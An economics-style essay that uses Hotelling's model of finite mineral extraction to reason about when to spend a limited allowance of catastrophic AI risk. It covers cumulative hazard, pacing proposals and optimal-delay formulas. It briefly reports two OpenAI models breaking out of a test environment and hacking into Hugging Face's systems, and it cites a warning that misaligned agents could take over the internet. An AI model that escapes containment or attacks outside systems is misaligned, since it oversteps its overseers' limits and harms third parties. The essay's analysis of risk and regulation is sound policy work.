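# Falling hazard per unit of AI capability as a reason to take catastrophic risk later

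## A limited allowance of catastrophic risk and what each capability step uses of it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence run some risk of catastrophe, such as an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems, each time they build a more capable model. If society will accept only a limited total amount of this risk, it has to decide when to take it. A given advance may become less dangerous over the years, as researchers learn to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment) and as defenses against misuse improve. That would be a reason to delay the advance. Similarly, a mine owner has a reason to leave ore in the ground if digging will soon be cheaper, a choice that economists analyze with Hotelling's rule on the use of finite resources.

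On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Shortly before, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development (full text in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They want "the option to buy time" but do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also do not say how much an extra month is worth, or whether a month now is worth more than a month later.

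### Hazard and where it comes from

The *hazard* of catastrophe is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard added up over time is the *cumulative hazard*, H. A hazard of 0.01 a month gives an H of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent. H and the probability are nearly equal when H is small, but the gap widens as H grows. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39.

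We count risk as hazard because probabilities do not add. Ten ventures that each carry a 10 percent chance of disaster carry a 65 percent chance together, not 100 percent, because some of the later disasters would strike a world that an earlier one had already ruined. Their hazards do add, so a *risk allowance*, the fixed total of catastrophic risk that society is willing to accept from AI over a period, is best stated as a cumulative hazard. An allowance of 10 percent is an H of 0.105.

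What uses it up? Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, separates two sources of danger, following a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State hazard* is the hazard per month of having AI of a given capability in the world, whether or not capability advances. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions, and the longer people use it, the more chances it has. *Step hazard* comes from the advance itself, from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It accrues with each *capability step*, meaning a given advance in what the most capable AI can do, and the amount per unit of capability is k. If F stands for the level of capability, the monthly hazard before any protection from safety research is

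h(F) + k(F) × (speed at which F rises),

where h is the state hazard. Doubling the speed doubles the second term, but the step then takes half as many months, so its total cost stays the same.

Suppose a capability step adds 0.10 to cumulative hazard, however long it takes, and state hazard adds 0.002 a month. A company that takes ten months over the step incurs a total of 0.12. One that takes twenty months incurs 0.14, or about a 13 percent chance of catastrophe. The slower company faces the same step hazard and ten more months of state hazard. A full pause stops step hazard only while it lasts. In this accounting, the case for delay depends on hazard falling in the meantime.

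Most of the worry that haste is itself dangerous fits the framework, because a hasty step is largely one that a company takes before safety researchers have had time to do much.

How much a society gains by waiting depends on why the hazard falls. In an *exogenous fall*, the hazard of the same step declines over time whatever the decision-maker does. If the rate of decline is g, then k(t) = k₀e^(−gt). Alignment research in universities would be an example if its pace didn't depend on how fast companies moved. An *endogenous fall* depends on safety spending, on building stronger models or on using them. Gan's model is mostly of this type. In it, a company builds up a stock of *safety knowledge*, S, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−S) and grows faster when the company devotes more computing power to safety research. A society that merely waits benefits from an exogenous fall, but it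 gains very little if researchers can learn what they need only from stronger models that it hasn't built.

### A cap of 1 percent a month

Explicit risk allowances are not current practice in AI. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, found that no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance, which they define as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers mostly decide what is acceptable by capability thresholds (specific capabilities trigger specific precautions), whereas UK nuclear regulators use numerical limits on risk.

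The proposal closest to an allowance appeared a week after the July statement. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI forecasts, sets out four options for US regulation. Three act on development directly: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, and a rule that only older models may help with AI research. The other limits risk itself, and the group considers it ideal if regulators can run it competently. Outside assessors with the access of an employee would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a threshold, such as 1 percent a month.

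The figure comes from a worked example. The group supposes that, at full speed, 18 months pass between the first AI that fully automates coding and an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without regulation, it puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75 percent. With the cap, the chance drops to about 40 percent, shared among three frontier companies. A probability of 40 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Dividing that by three companies and 18 months gives 0.0095, or roughly 1 percent per company per month. If the cap stretched the same development over 30 months, the same total would allow each company only about 0.6 percent a month.

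All of these inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. Gan calibrates a model to them and stresses that the results show what the judgments imply and are not estimates. Other forecasters are much less pessimistic. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which puts the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

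The 1 percent limit also does not reflect what the public would tolerate. The AI Futures Project suggests aiming for whatever level of risk the United States could achieve alone without losing its lead over China, then tightening the limit if China regulates too and loosening it if China speeds up. The group calls the resulting threshold enormously high. US aviation regulators require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A 1 percent risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the event would be far worse than an aircraft failure.

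The cap also applies to each month separately, so a company that incurs 0.2 percent in March cannot carry the other 0.8 over to April. It may have to delay a step that would break the limit, but the cap gives it no reason to delay one that fits. The cap sets a total allowance only when it is added up over a period. Three companies that each incur 1 percent a month for 18 months reach a cumulative hazard of 0.54, or about a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. If a regulator fixed that total and let the companies decide when to use it, each would have to ask whether its next step was worth taking now.

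### What waiting buys

The argument for taking the risk later is that the allowance is fixed, so any hazard society incurs on a step this year leaves less for steps in later years. If the same step will use less of the allowance next year, taking it now wastes the difference, which society could have kept for another step. The faster the hazard per unit of capability (k) falls, the more of the allowance society wastes by taking the step now.

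Suppose society allows a 10 percent total risk of catastrophe, and a capability step carries a 10 percent risk today that halves every two years (a g of about 0.35 a year). The allowance covers one such step now, two if society waits two years, and four if it waits four. These numbers are invented, and evidence is needed to establish whether hazard is falling at anything like that rate.

The illustration also assumes that no later step is more dangerous than the first, which makes waiting look better than it should. This assumption is doubtful, because in Gan's scenario three quarters of the cumulative hazard at full speed falls in the upper half of the capability range. The last column of the table shows the results if each step is twice as hazardous as the one before it.

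| Years waited | Cumulative hazard of the first step | Steps affordable if all cost the same | Steps affordable if each costs twice the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 (10%) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.053 (5.1%) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.026 (2.6%) | 4 | 2.25 |

Waiting still helps, but a four-year wait now allows a little over one extra capability step instead of three. The argument depends on comparing the hazard of the same step at two dates. That hazard could fall every year while the world grows more dangerous, because companies keep moving on to harder steps.

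### A permission or a ceiling

People mean two different things by an allowance of risk. Campos and colleagues describe a risk tolerance as a "budget" that developers may "spend" up to the limit. They divide it among capabilities, so a company that values progress in coding, say, could allot more of it there. The budget could also be divided over time. On this reading, risk within the limit is permitted, and leaving some of it unused means that society forgoes an advance.

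Industrial safety regulators usually mean something stricter by a risk limit than an allowance to be used up. They treat the risk as bad in itself, even below the limit, so nobody is entitled to take more just because the limit permits it. The UK's Ministry of Defence wrote in a 2013 leaflet on risk criteria that "'Tolerable' does not mean 'acceptable'", and that whoever runs a tolerated risk must keep it under review and reduce it further when possible. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, follows the same principle for major accident hazards. Under its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, risks between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable are tolerable only when they are as low as reasonably practicable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) presents this arrangement as a model for AI.

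Both readings favor waiting in the 10 percent illustration, but they can lead to different numbers of steps and different total risks. After four years, someone who treats the allowance as a permission takes four steps, and the total risk is still 10 percent. Someone who treats it as a ceiling may take only the one step originally considered, at a risk of 2.6 percent, and leave the rest of the allowance unused. A step today is also harder to justify under the ceiling reading. If two years of delay would halve the step's hazard, it is difficult to call the present hazard as low as reasonably practicable, unless the delay has serious enough drawbacks of its own.

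The permission reading has a weakness that the ceiling reading mostly avoids. Hazard is conditional on survival, so a society that survives a risky step can grant itself a new allowance. If everyone expects this, the allowance is no longer scarce and there is no point in saving it. Someone who thinks the hazard is bad in itself still has a reason to wait until the step is safer.

### Four positions on timing

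Even people who accept this accounting disagree about when to act. The case for waiting goes back at least to *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), which favors delaying a superintelligent system as long as another year raises the odds of a safe launch by proportionally more than the year's other dangers lower the odds of surviving to attempt it. The case for going sooner is that delay also harms people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient who faces risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. It also finds that, under many assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Another option is to wait for a *safety backstop*, a technology that would deliver the same capability with negligible hazard, perhaps at extra cost.

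## Falling extraction costs in the economics of mines

The argument for taking the risk later uses the logic of a model of mining that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1931. American conservationists had argued that private owners would exhaust the country's minerals too fast, and Hotelling wanted to work out how fast a profit-seeking owner would extract them. His article, *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources*, got little serious attention until the 1970s. Gaudet (2007), in *Natural resource economics under the rule of Hotelling*, attributes this partly to the article's mathematics, which the *Economic Journal* had considered too difficult to print.

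### Price, cost and scarcity rent

Ore in the ground makes its owner money only by rising in value. An owner who digs up a ton today can sell it, pay for the digging and invest the rest at interest. Leaving it in the ground makes sense only if the profit from that ton will grow enough to make up for the lost interest.

Suppose a ton of ore earns $100 today after extraction costs, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If owners expect it to earn $103 next year, they all dig now. The extra ore lowers today's price, and because less is left for next year, next year's price rises. If they expect $110, they hold back, and the opposite happens. Prices settle only when owners expect $105.

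Economists call this net amount, the market price minus the cost of extracting one more ton, the *scarcity rent*. Hotelling's rule is that the rent rises at the rate of interest. If p is the price, c the extraction cost, λ₀ the rent today and r the interest rate, then

p(t) = c(t) + λ₀e^(rt).

The rent exists because ore is limited. A ton sold today can't be sold later, and the rent is the value of the later sale that the owner gives up. If there were enough ore for every future buyer, the rent would be zero and the price would equal the extraction cost. In the analogy with AI, the stock of ore corresponds to the risk allowance, and the present value of the rent corresponds to the *risk price*, μ, which is the value of one more unit of the allowance.

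### Fifty units of ore and two periods

*Falling extraction costs due to new technology* (Wilcoxen, 2006) is a student problem small enough to solve by hand. A society has 50 units of ore to divide between two periods a generation apart, and the interest rate over that generation is 100 percent. In each period the price is 100 − Q, where Q is the quantity sold.

Start with an extraction cost of $40 in both periods. The rent is then 60 − Q₁ in the first period and 60 − Q₂ in the second, and by Hotelling's rule it has to double:

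60 − Q₂ = 2 × (60 − Q₁), with Q₁ + Q₂ = 50.

The solution is to extract 36.7 units in the first period and 13.3 in the second. The price rises from $63.3 to $86.7, and the rent from $23.3 to $46.7. Most of the ore is mined in the first period because second-period proceeds count for half as much.

Now suppose the owner knows that new technology will cut the cost to $20 in the second period. Under the old schedule, the last unit sold in the first period earns $23.3. If the owner held it back, it would earn the old second-period rent of $46.7 plus the $20 saved on digging. That is $66.7 a generation from now, or $33.3 today, so holding it back pays. Each unit held back raises the first-period price and lowers the second-period one, so the advantage shrinks. It disappears when

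80 − Q₂ = 2 × (60 − Q₁),

which gives 30 units first and 20 later, at prices of $70 and $80. The first-period rent is now $30 and the second-period rent $60. Digging in the first period costs exactly what it did before, yet the ore has become more valuable, because each unit used now is a unit that someone could have extracted later at half the cost.

The shift is fairly modest. With these numbers, each $3 cut in the later cost moves one unit of ore to the second period. Even if later digging were free, the owner would still sell 23.3 units in the first period. A lower interest rate would make the shift larger. At zero interest, the same fall in cost moves ten units instead of 6.7.

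Rescheduling to wait for the cheaper technology also accounts for only about a fifth of the benefit. The rest comes from the technology itself. If the cost stays at $40, the ore is worth $1,883 to society in present value (what buyers would be willing to pay, less the cost of digging). If the cost falls and the owner keeps to the old schedule, it is worth $2,017. Moving to the best schedule adds another $33.

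Falling costs are a reason to wait only if the ore is also scarce enough that present and future users compete for it. If the society had 140 units or more, it would use 60 in the first period whatever happened to costs afterward, because digging up a unit now would not leave anyone short later.

Wilcoxen assumes that everyone knows about the fall in extraction costs in advance and that it does not depend on how much ore anyone has extracted. In the terms used for AI, the fall is exogenous. An owner who did not foresee it would sell 36.7 units at the start, as before. If miners could learn the cheaper method only by digging, digging less at first would also delay the saving.

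### Falling prices that later rise

With many periods instead of two, falling costs can change the direction of prices. Gaudet works out the case in which extraction cost declines at a steady rate α. If s is the share of extraction cost in the price, the price grows at the rate

r × (1 − s) − α × s.

If the interest rate is 5 percent and extraction cost falls by 3 percent a year, the price falls by 1.4 percent a year when extraction cost makes up 80 percent of it, and rises by 1.8 percent a year when extraction cost makes up 40 percent. Because cost shrinks while rent grows, the cost share s declines over time, so a price that starts out falling must eventually rise. In this example, the price starts rising once s drops below 62.5 percent.

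If demand stays the same, buyers take more ore as the price falls and less as it rises. Extraction therefore increases until the price reaches its lowest point, then declines. With constant costs, extraction would decline from the first day.

Slade (1982), in *Trends in Nonrenewable Natural-Resource Commodity Prices*, proposed this U-shaped path to reconcile Hotelling with the decades-long fall in many mineral prices. In the model, miners can also move on to poorer ore as the best runs out. Slade's main example was copper. Between 1900 and about 1980, the average grade of copper ore mined in the United States fell from about 5 percent to 0.7 percent, which should have made copper more expensive. Its real price nevertheless fell until about 1940, because large earth-moving machines allowed strip-mining of very poor deposits, and froth flotation, which uses bubbles to separate mineral grains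 from crushed rock, made it cheap to concentrate the ore. By 1940 the industry had gained most of what it could from both technologies. Nothing comparable replaced them, and the declining grade began to push costs up. Slade's clearest case of a rising price is tin, whose ores were unsuited to flotation.

Poorer ore resembles the harder capability steps that come after the easy ones. Copper mining's history also gives reason to doubt any model in which costs, or hazards, fall at a constant rate forever. A few inventions produced most of the decline in copper's extraction costs, and the decline stopped once miners had fully adopted them.

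Slade fitted straight lines and U-shaped curves to the real prices of eleven metals and fuels from 1870 to 1978. Some of the straight lines sloped up and others down, but the curves bent upward for every commodity, and the bend was statistically significant for all except lead. All eleven prices had passed their low points before the oil shock of 1973. Slade concluded that minerals were becoming scarcer.

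### How well the rule fits mineral prices

Later prices did not bear this out. By 1997 Slade and the economist Henry Thille acknowledged that there was "little evidence of sustained trends" (quoted in Antypas, Koundouri and Kourogenis, *Hotelling Rules*, 2013). Antypas and colleagues fitted waves to the prices of the same eleven commodities, and for most of them a wave did better than Slade's curve. If they are right, an upturn may be part of a cycle and be followed by another fall.

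Over long periods, most mineral prices have been roughly flat. Gaudet looked at ten minerals in the United States, most of them from 1870 or 1900 to 2004, and found that none had an average yearly price change significantly different from zero. *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer, 2019) reports stable price trends for almost all major non-renewable resources from 1700 to 2018, even though extraction grew enormously. *Hotelling's Rule Repealed?* (Schmidt, 1988) compares yearly price changes for copper, iron, lead, zinc and oil with interest rates. Under the simplest form of Hotelling's rule, the two should move one for one. The estimated relationship was slightly negative for all five, but prices were too noisy to strictly rule out the one-for-one relationship.

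A flat price does not refute the rule, because the rule is about rent, which can rise at a flat price if extraction costs fall. Economists can rarely observe rent directly, so they have to estimate it. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, reviewed these attempts and found that most did not support the rule. One estimate for the Canadian nickel industry put the rent at no more than 5 percent of the metal's value, which is unsurprising because known reserves were about 70 times annual extraction. Detailed records from one underground mine implied that its owner faced a negative interest rate.

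The best result came from old-growth forests in the US Pacific Northwest, which take so long to grow that they are effectively non-renewable. Logging companies bid for the right to cut them, so the rent can be read from the winning bids, which implied a plausible interest rate of 8.6 percent. Livernois, who took part in that study, points out that the expected stock of timber probably changed little during those years, whereas mining companies keep revising their estimates of how much ore they have.

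Technical change is one explanation for the flat prices. Lin and Wagner (2007), in *Steady-state growth in a Hotelling model of resource extraction*, built a version of the model in which better technology lowers costs while depletion raises them. When the balance between the two matches the growth of demand, prices stay constant. They tested the model on data for 14 minerals from 1970 to 2004 and validated it for eight.

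Livernois doubts that cheaper extraction can be the whole explanation, because economists measure mineral prices against the prices of other goods, which technology has made cheaper too. In Canadian asbestos mining, better technology alone would have raised productivity by 76 percent between 1953 and 1982, about as much as in textiles. But the ore was getting worse, so productivity rose by only 13 percent. On those figures, asbestos should have become more expensive relative to cloth.

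Part of the answer is that the stock of usable minerals kept growing. In 1987 the US Geological Survey gave no more than a 5 percent chance that the world had as much as 222 billion barrels of oil left to discover and develop. Livernois calculates that by the time of his review, producers had pumped 478 billion barrels since 1988, and proved reserves still exceeded 1,000 billion. Every upward revision lowers the rent because it makes each barrel less scarce.

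*Optimal Exploration* makes the same point about discoveries more formally.

In *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022), the price rises at the rate of interest on average across all possible futures, but more slowly in those where unexplored ground remains. All past prices come from a world where unexplored ground remains. This would explain why tests on past prices reject the rule that prices rise at the rate of interest, while forward-looking tests, which compare what investors pay for reserves with the current rent, generally do not. Livernois is less convinced by the forward-looking tests. An early one supported the rule, but several later ones found reserves selling for about half of what the simple rule implies.

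*What Drives Mineral Commodity Prices?* (Capliez, Grekou and colleagues, 2026) studies up to 65 minerals since 1900 and attributes most price movements to changes in demand, especially demand for the particular metal. It finds little sign that growing scarcity was the main cause. Peyret and Gonand (2024) judge that tests of the rule have so far produced no consensus.

This record counts against the rule more as a description of markets than as advice. An owner with a fixed stock and a reliable forecast of falling costs should still hold some ore back, whether or not real mining companies do. But the stock of minerals was much less fixed than in the model, and where rents were tiny, owners had little reason to save ore for later. The argument about AI likewise depends on the allowance of risk being both fixed and scarce.

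### Cheaper digging and better recovery

Lower extraction costs save a mine money, but each ton it sells still reduces its stock of ore by a ton. Hazard uses up the risk allowance itself, so progress in safety is closer to better recovery in mining, where each unit sold takes less ore out of the stock. Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change and Endogenous Growth*, model technology in a similar way, with companies investing in it to turn unprofitable deposits into usable reserves.

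The difference affects the timing. In another version of the two-period problem, the digging cost stays at $40 throughout, but each unit sold in the second period takes only half a unit of ore, or only a quarter.

| Change in the second period | Units sold first | First-period price | First-period rent per unit of ore | Units sold second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | $63.3 | $23.3 | 13.3 |
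| Digging cost falls to $20 | 30 | $70 | $30 | 20 |
| Each unit sold takes half the ore | 33.3 | $66.7 | $26.7 | 33.3 |
| Each unit sold takes a quarter of the ore | 37.8 | $62.2 | $22.2 | 48.9 |

When recovery doubles, the owner waits a little, as when digging gets cheaper. When it quadruples, the owner sells more in the first period than if there had been no progress. Better recovery gives the owner a reason to save ore, because each ton will yield more later, but it also means later buyers need much less ore. With these numbers, the second effect outweighs the first once a unit sold takes less than about 29 percent of the ore it used to.

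So if the allowance is a permission and each period brings its own demand for new steps, a society that expects very rapid progress in safety might reasonably use more of its allowance now, because it would expect later steps to need hardly any. This reasoning does not apply to when to take one particular step, which still uses less of the allowance if society takes it later.

### Coal, copper and capability

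A capability is more like copper than coal, because once society has it, it can keep yielding benefits every year, and a delay forgoes the benefits of the years in between. Copper can stay in use for decades, while coal is gone once burned. Gaudet notes that seven of the ten minerals in his price data are durable in this sense. Buyers of a durable metal want a certain amount in use, not a fresh supply each year, so its market price can keep falling as metal accumulates above ground, even while the rent on the ore below rises at the rate of interest.

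If a resource is durable, its owner may have no reason to wait. Suppose the 50 units in the two-period problem are a metal that never wears out, and that in each period an additional unit is worth $100 minus $1 for each unit already in use. The digging cost again falls from $40 to $20. Postponing a unit saves $40 now and costs $20 a generation later, or $10 in present value, for a net saving of $30. But the first generation loses the use of that unit, which is worth at least $50 even for the last of the 50. The owner should therefore extract everything at once, even if digging would later be free, because waiting would then save only $40 per unit.

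The example makes the loss from waiting look especially large because the only possible delay is a whole generation. A one-year delay would lose only one year's use of the metal, and a fast enough fall in extraction cost could make up for that. Unlike copper, an AI capability adds state hazard for as long as it is in the world, which is another reason to delay.

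## The case for waiting while the hazard falls

Delaying a lasting capability is worthwhile only if the hazard falls fast enough to make up for the lost years of benefits. Economists answer this kind of question by calculating what an investment would be worth at each possible date and choosing the date with the highest value. *Invest or Exit?* (2019), a study of investment by firms with declining profits, credits the approach to a 1968 article by the economist Yoram Barzel on when to adopt a new technology.

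### The best date for one lasting step

Take a single capability step that yields a benefit worth v every year once society has taken it. Today it would use k₀ of the risk allowance. In t years it would use only k₀e^(−gt). If each unit of the allowance is worth μ (the risk price) and the discount rate is ρ, the present value of taking the step in year t is

(v/ρ)e^(−ρt) − μk₀e^(−gt).

The first term is the benefit. A payment of 1 a year forever is worth 1/ρ today, or about 33 at a discount rate of 3 percent, and delaying the payments by t years multiplies this value by e^(−ρt). The second term is the cost, the hazard of the step at that date times the risk price μ. It isn't discounted because μ is already a present value. Allowance that society doesn't use this year remains available next year, and under Hotelling's rule a unit of it has the same present value whenever society uses it.

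At the best date, the benefits lost by waiting a little longer just equal the hazard saved:

ve^(−ρt) = μgk₀e^(−gt).

On the left is a year of benefits, in present value. On the right is the cost of the step at that date times g, the share of it that a year of safety progress removes. Solving for t gives

t* = ln(μgk₀/v)/(g − ρ).

If the result is negative, the saving is already too small to pay for the delay, and society should take the step now.

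The formula applies only if g is greater than ρ. Before discounting, the risk price rises at the rate ρ, as the rent on ore does, while the allowance the step needs falls at the rate g. If g is below ρ, the cost of the step therefore rises every year, even though the step is getting safer. The best choice is then to take the step now if its benefits exceed its cost today (v/ρ is greater than μk₀), and never to take it otherwise.

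If v = 1, ρ = 3 percent and μk₀ = 20, the allowance that the step would use today is worth 20 times the step's yearly benefit. If the step carries a 10 percent risk (a hazard of 0.105), a year of benefits is worth about half a percentage point of hazard. The step is already worth taking, since its benefits (v/ρ = 33.3) exceed the allowance's value of 20 by 13.3, but waiting may be better still.

| Yearly rate of fall in hazard (g) | Best delay | Hazard of the step by then, as a share of today's | Net value at the best date |
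|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 100% | 13.3 |
| 10% | 9.9 years | 37% | 17.3 |
| 30% | 6.6 years | 14% | 24.6 |
| 100% | 3.1 years | 5% | 29.5 |

These are continuous rates, so a g of 100 percent means that the hazard drops by 63 percent in a year, not to zero.

The best delay is short when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. At 5 percent, the first year of waiting reduces an expected loss of 20 years of benefits by one year, which equals the year of benefits given up by waiting. Slower progress saves less. At 100 percent, the expected loss after three years is only about 0.9 years of benefits, so even removing all the remaining hazard would only roughly make up for another year of waiting. The best delay is longest when g is about 10 percent. Above that, more optimism about safety research shortens the best delay but makes waiting more valuable.

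This is also why the argument doesn't justify waiting forever, even though next year will always be safer. Each further year of delay reduces the risk by less than the one before, but still gives up a year of benefits.

People who think the risk is worse than this will want to wait longer, but how much longer depends on g. If μk₀ is doubled to 40, the step is not worth taking today. At a g of 10 percent, it becomes worth taking after about 3 years, and the best date moves from 9.9 years away to 19.8. At 30 percent, the same doubling adds 2.6 years to the wait, and at 100 percent it adds less than nine months. So if safety progress is fast, two people can disagree a lot about how bad the risk is and still nearly agree on when to take the step.

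### When every step gets safer

The formula holds μ fixed, which is reasonable if progress makes one step safer and doesn't affect the others. But a better way to train or monitor AI systems would probably make many steps safer at once. The same allowance would then cover more steps, and each unit of it would be worth less. As with better recovery in the mining example, though, μ may drop only if progress is fairly rapid.

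A drop in μ can shorten the wait considerably. Halving μ eliminates the ten-year wait when g is 10 percent, cuts the wait from 6.6 years to 4.1 when g is 30 percent, and cuts it from 3.1 years to 2.4 when g is 100 percent. If the allowance grew large enough to cover every step anyone wanted, μ would be zero and there would be no reason to wait.

This last result holds only for someone who treats the allowance as permission to take risk up to that amount. If the allowance is only a ceiling, more hazard is still worse even when plenty of the allowance is left, so that version of the case for waiting is harder to undermine.

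### Waiting to find out

The argument does not require confidence that the hazard is falling, because society can end a delay whenever it likes but may be unable to undo a capability step. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, study decisions of this kind, in which an investor can't recover the cost and the benefit fluctuates unpredictably. They describe a trade-off in which waiting can bring a larger net benefit but delays it.

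Suppose that in the worked example g is either 30 percent or zero, and that waiting a year would reveal which. If g is zero, society takes the step a year late and loses about 1. If g is 30 percent, society keeps waiting until the best date and ends up 11.3 better off than if it had taken the step immediately. The first year of waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that g is 30 percent is above about 8 percent.

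This argument for waiting is weakest in assuming that a year is enough to find out how far safety research reduces hazard, which Gan notes nobody has measured. If this is no clearer after a year, the same reasoning supports waiting a second year and then a third, and the losses add up. The argument therefore depends on a good plan for measuring progress in the meantime.

### A background risk in place of an allowance

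Binder's 2021 model leads to a similar rule without a risk allowance. In the model, humanity faces a background extinction rate, r, from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. At any time it can build a superintelligent system, which is aligned with probability a. An aligned system lets humanity achieve its full potential, and a misaligned one causes extinction. The only goal is to maximize the chance of achieving that potential, so earlier benefits are worth no more than later ones.

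The chance of surviving t years without the system is e^(−rt), and the chance of overall success is that number times a(t). Humanity should therefore wait while the proportional yearly gain in a exceeds r. For example, if another year would raise the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 52 percent, the proportional gain is 4 percent, 40 times a background risk of 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that the risk of the launch itself, 1 − a, falls at a rate δ. The wait should end when that risk reaches

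r/(r + δ).

With r at 0.1 percent a year and δ at 10 percent, this is about 1 percent. The initial risk affects only how long it takes to reach that level. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the wait lasts 39 years. Background threats have about a 4 percent chance of ending humanity during that time, but the overall chance of success still rises from 50 to 95 percent.

Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to take a risk of a few percent. The model also implies that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch the system however dangerous it is, because waiting forever means certain extinction.

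The two rules are closely related. When r is small, Binder's threshold is roughly r/δ, the hazard of a year's wait divided by the rate at which the launch gets safer. In the allowance rule, the hazard of the step at the best date is, apart from discounting, v/μ divided by g, where v/μ is the hazard society would accept to get the benefits a year sooner. That ratio is about 0.5 percent in the worked example, five times Binder's background risk. People who care about getting the benefits soon will accept a more dangerous step than people who care only about humanity's long-run survival.

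The acceptable risk also depends on whose survival counts. Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals, than about humanity's. A government that fears nuclear attack may estimate a much higher r. If it puts its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year, then under the formula it should launch the AI when the risk falls to 9 percent, though humanity would do better if it waited until the risk fell to 1 percent.

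Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk by bringing the danger below the selfish actor's threshold while it is still above humanity's. This assumes that someone would have used the extra time before a later launch, for example to stop it or to agree on a stricter standard. Otherwise, the selfish actor would have launched anyway once the risk fell to 9 percent, and a technique that cuts it from 12 percent to 8 makes the launch earlier but slightly safer.

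### Carlsmith's estimate of the price of delay

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, roughly estimates how much a year's delay must reduce AI risk to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent, die each year. For existential catastrophes unrelated to AI, Carlsmith uses a risk of 0.1 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent a century. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both these deaths and this risk, delay is worthwhile if each year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

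Carlsmith thinks the risk can quite easily fall fast enough to justify delay for some years, though maybe not for decades. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay removes 2 percentage points. That is enough to justify waiting, whether one cares about the survival of civilization or only about the people alive today. Once the risk has fallen to 5 percent, another year removes only half a point, which still justifies delay for someone concerned with civilization's survival, but not for someone concerned only with people alive today. Bostrom's models, which consider only people alive today, generally favor shorter delays.

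The estimate is for an idealized slowdown that covers everyone, has no side effects and ends when it should. Even then, Carlsmith's main doubt is that the world might become more dangerous in other ways during the wait, for instance because weaker AI makes biological weapons easier to build. Carlsmith also criticizes advocates of restraint who would wait for a formal proof of safety or a near-total consensus, or who favor restraint at a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how fast the risk is falling. By the arithmetic above, holding to a very high fixed standard can do more harm than it prevents.

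Carlsmith argues, against a common objection, that a country that waits won't necessarily lose to one that doesn't. In an example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. It makes sense for the first country to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is patient, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which few prizes would justify. Mutual rushing and mutual waiting can each sustain themselves, so it matters what each country expects of the other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same two patterns in a formal game between firms when the hazard is moderate. Carlsmith accepts that the example breaks down if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it will rush whatever the other does.

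### Amodei's case for pacing

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic committed to giving these evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The plan's other two steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

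Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which did little damage. Amodei argues that a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He warns that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

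Both are reasons to think that the next steps are dangerous, but they don't show that the same steps will be less dangerous later. Amodei addresses this question by arguing that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers could have done little with extra time. Amodei compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. An extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could therefore greatly reduce the risk.

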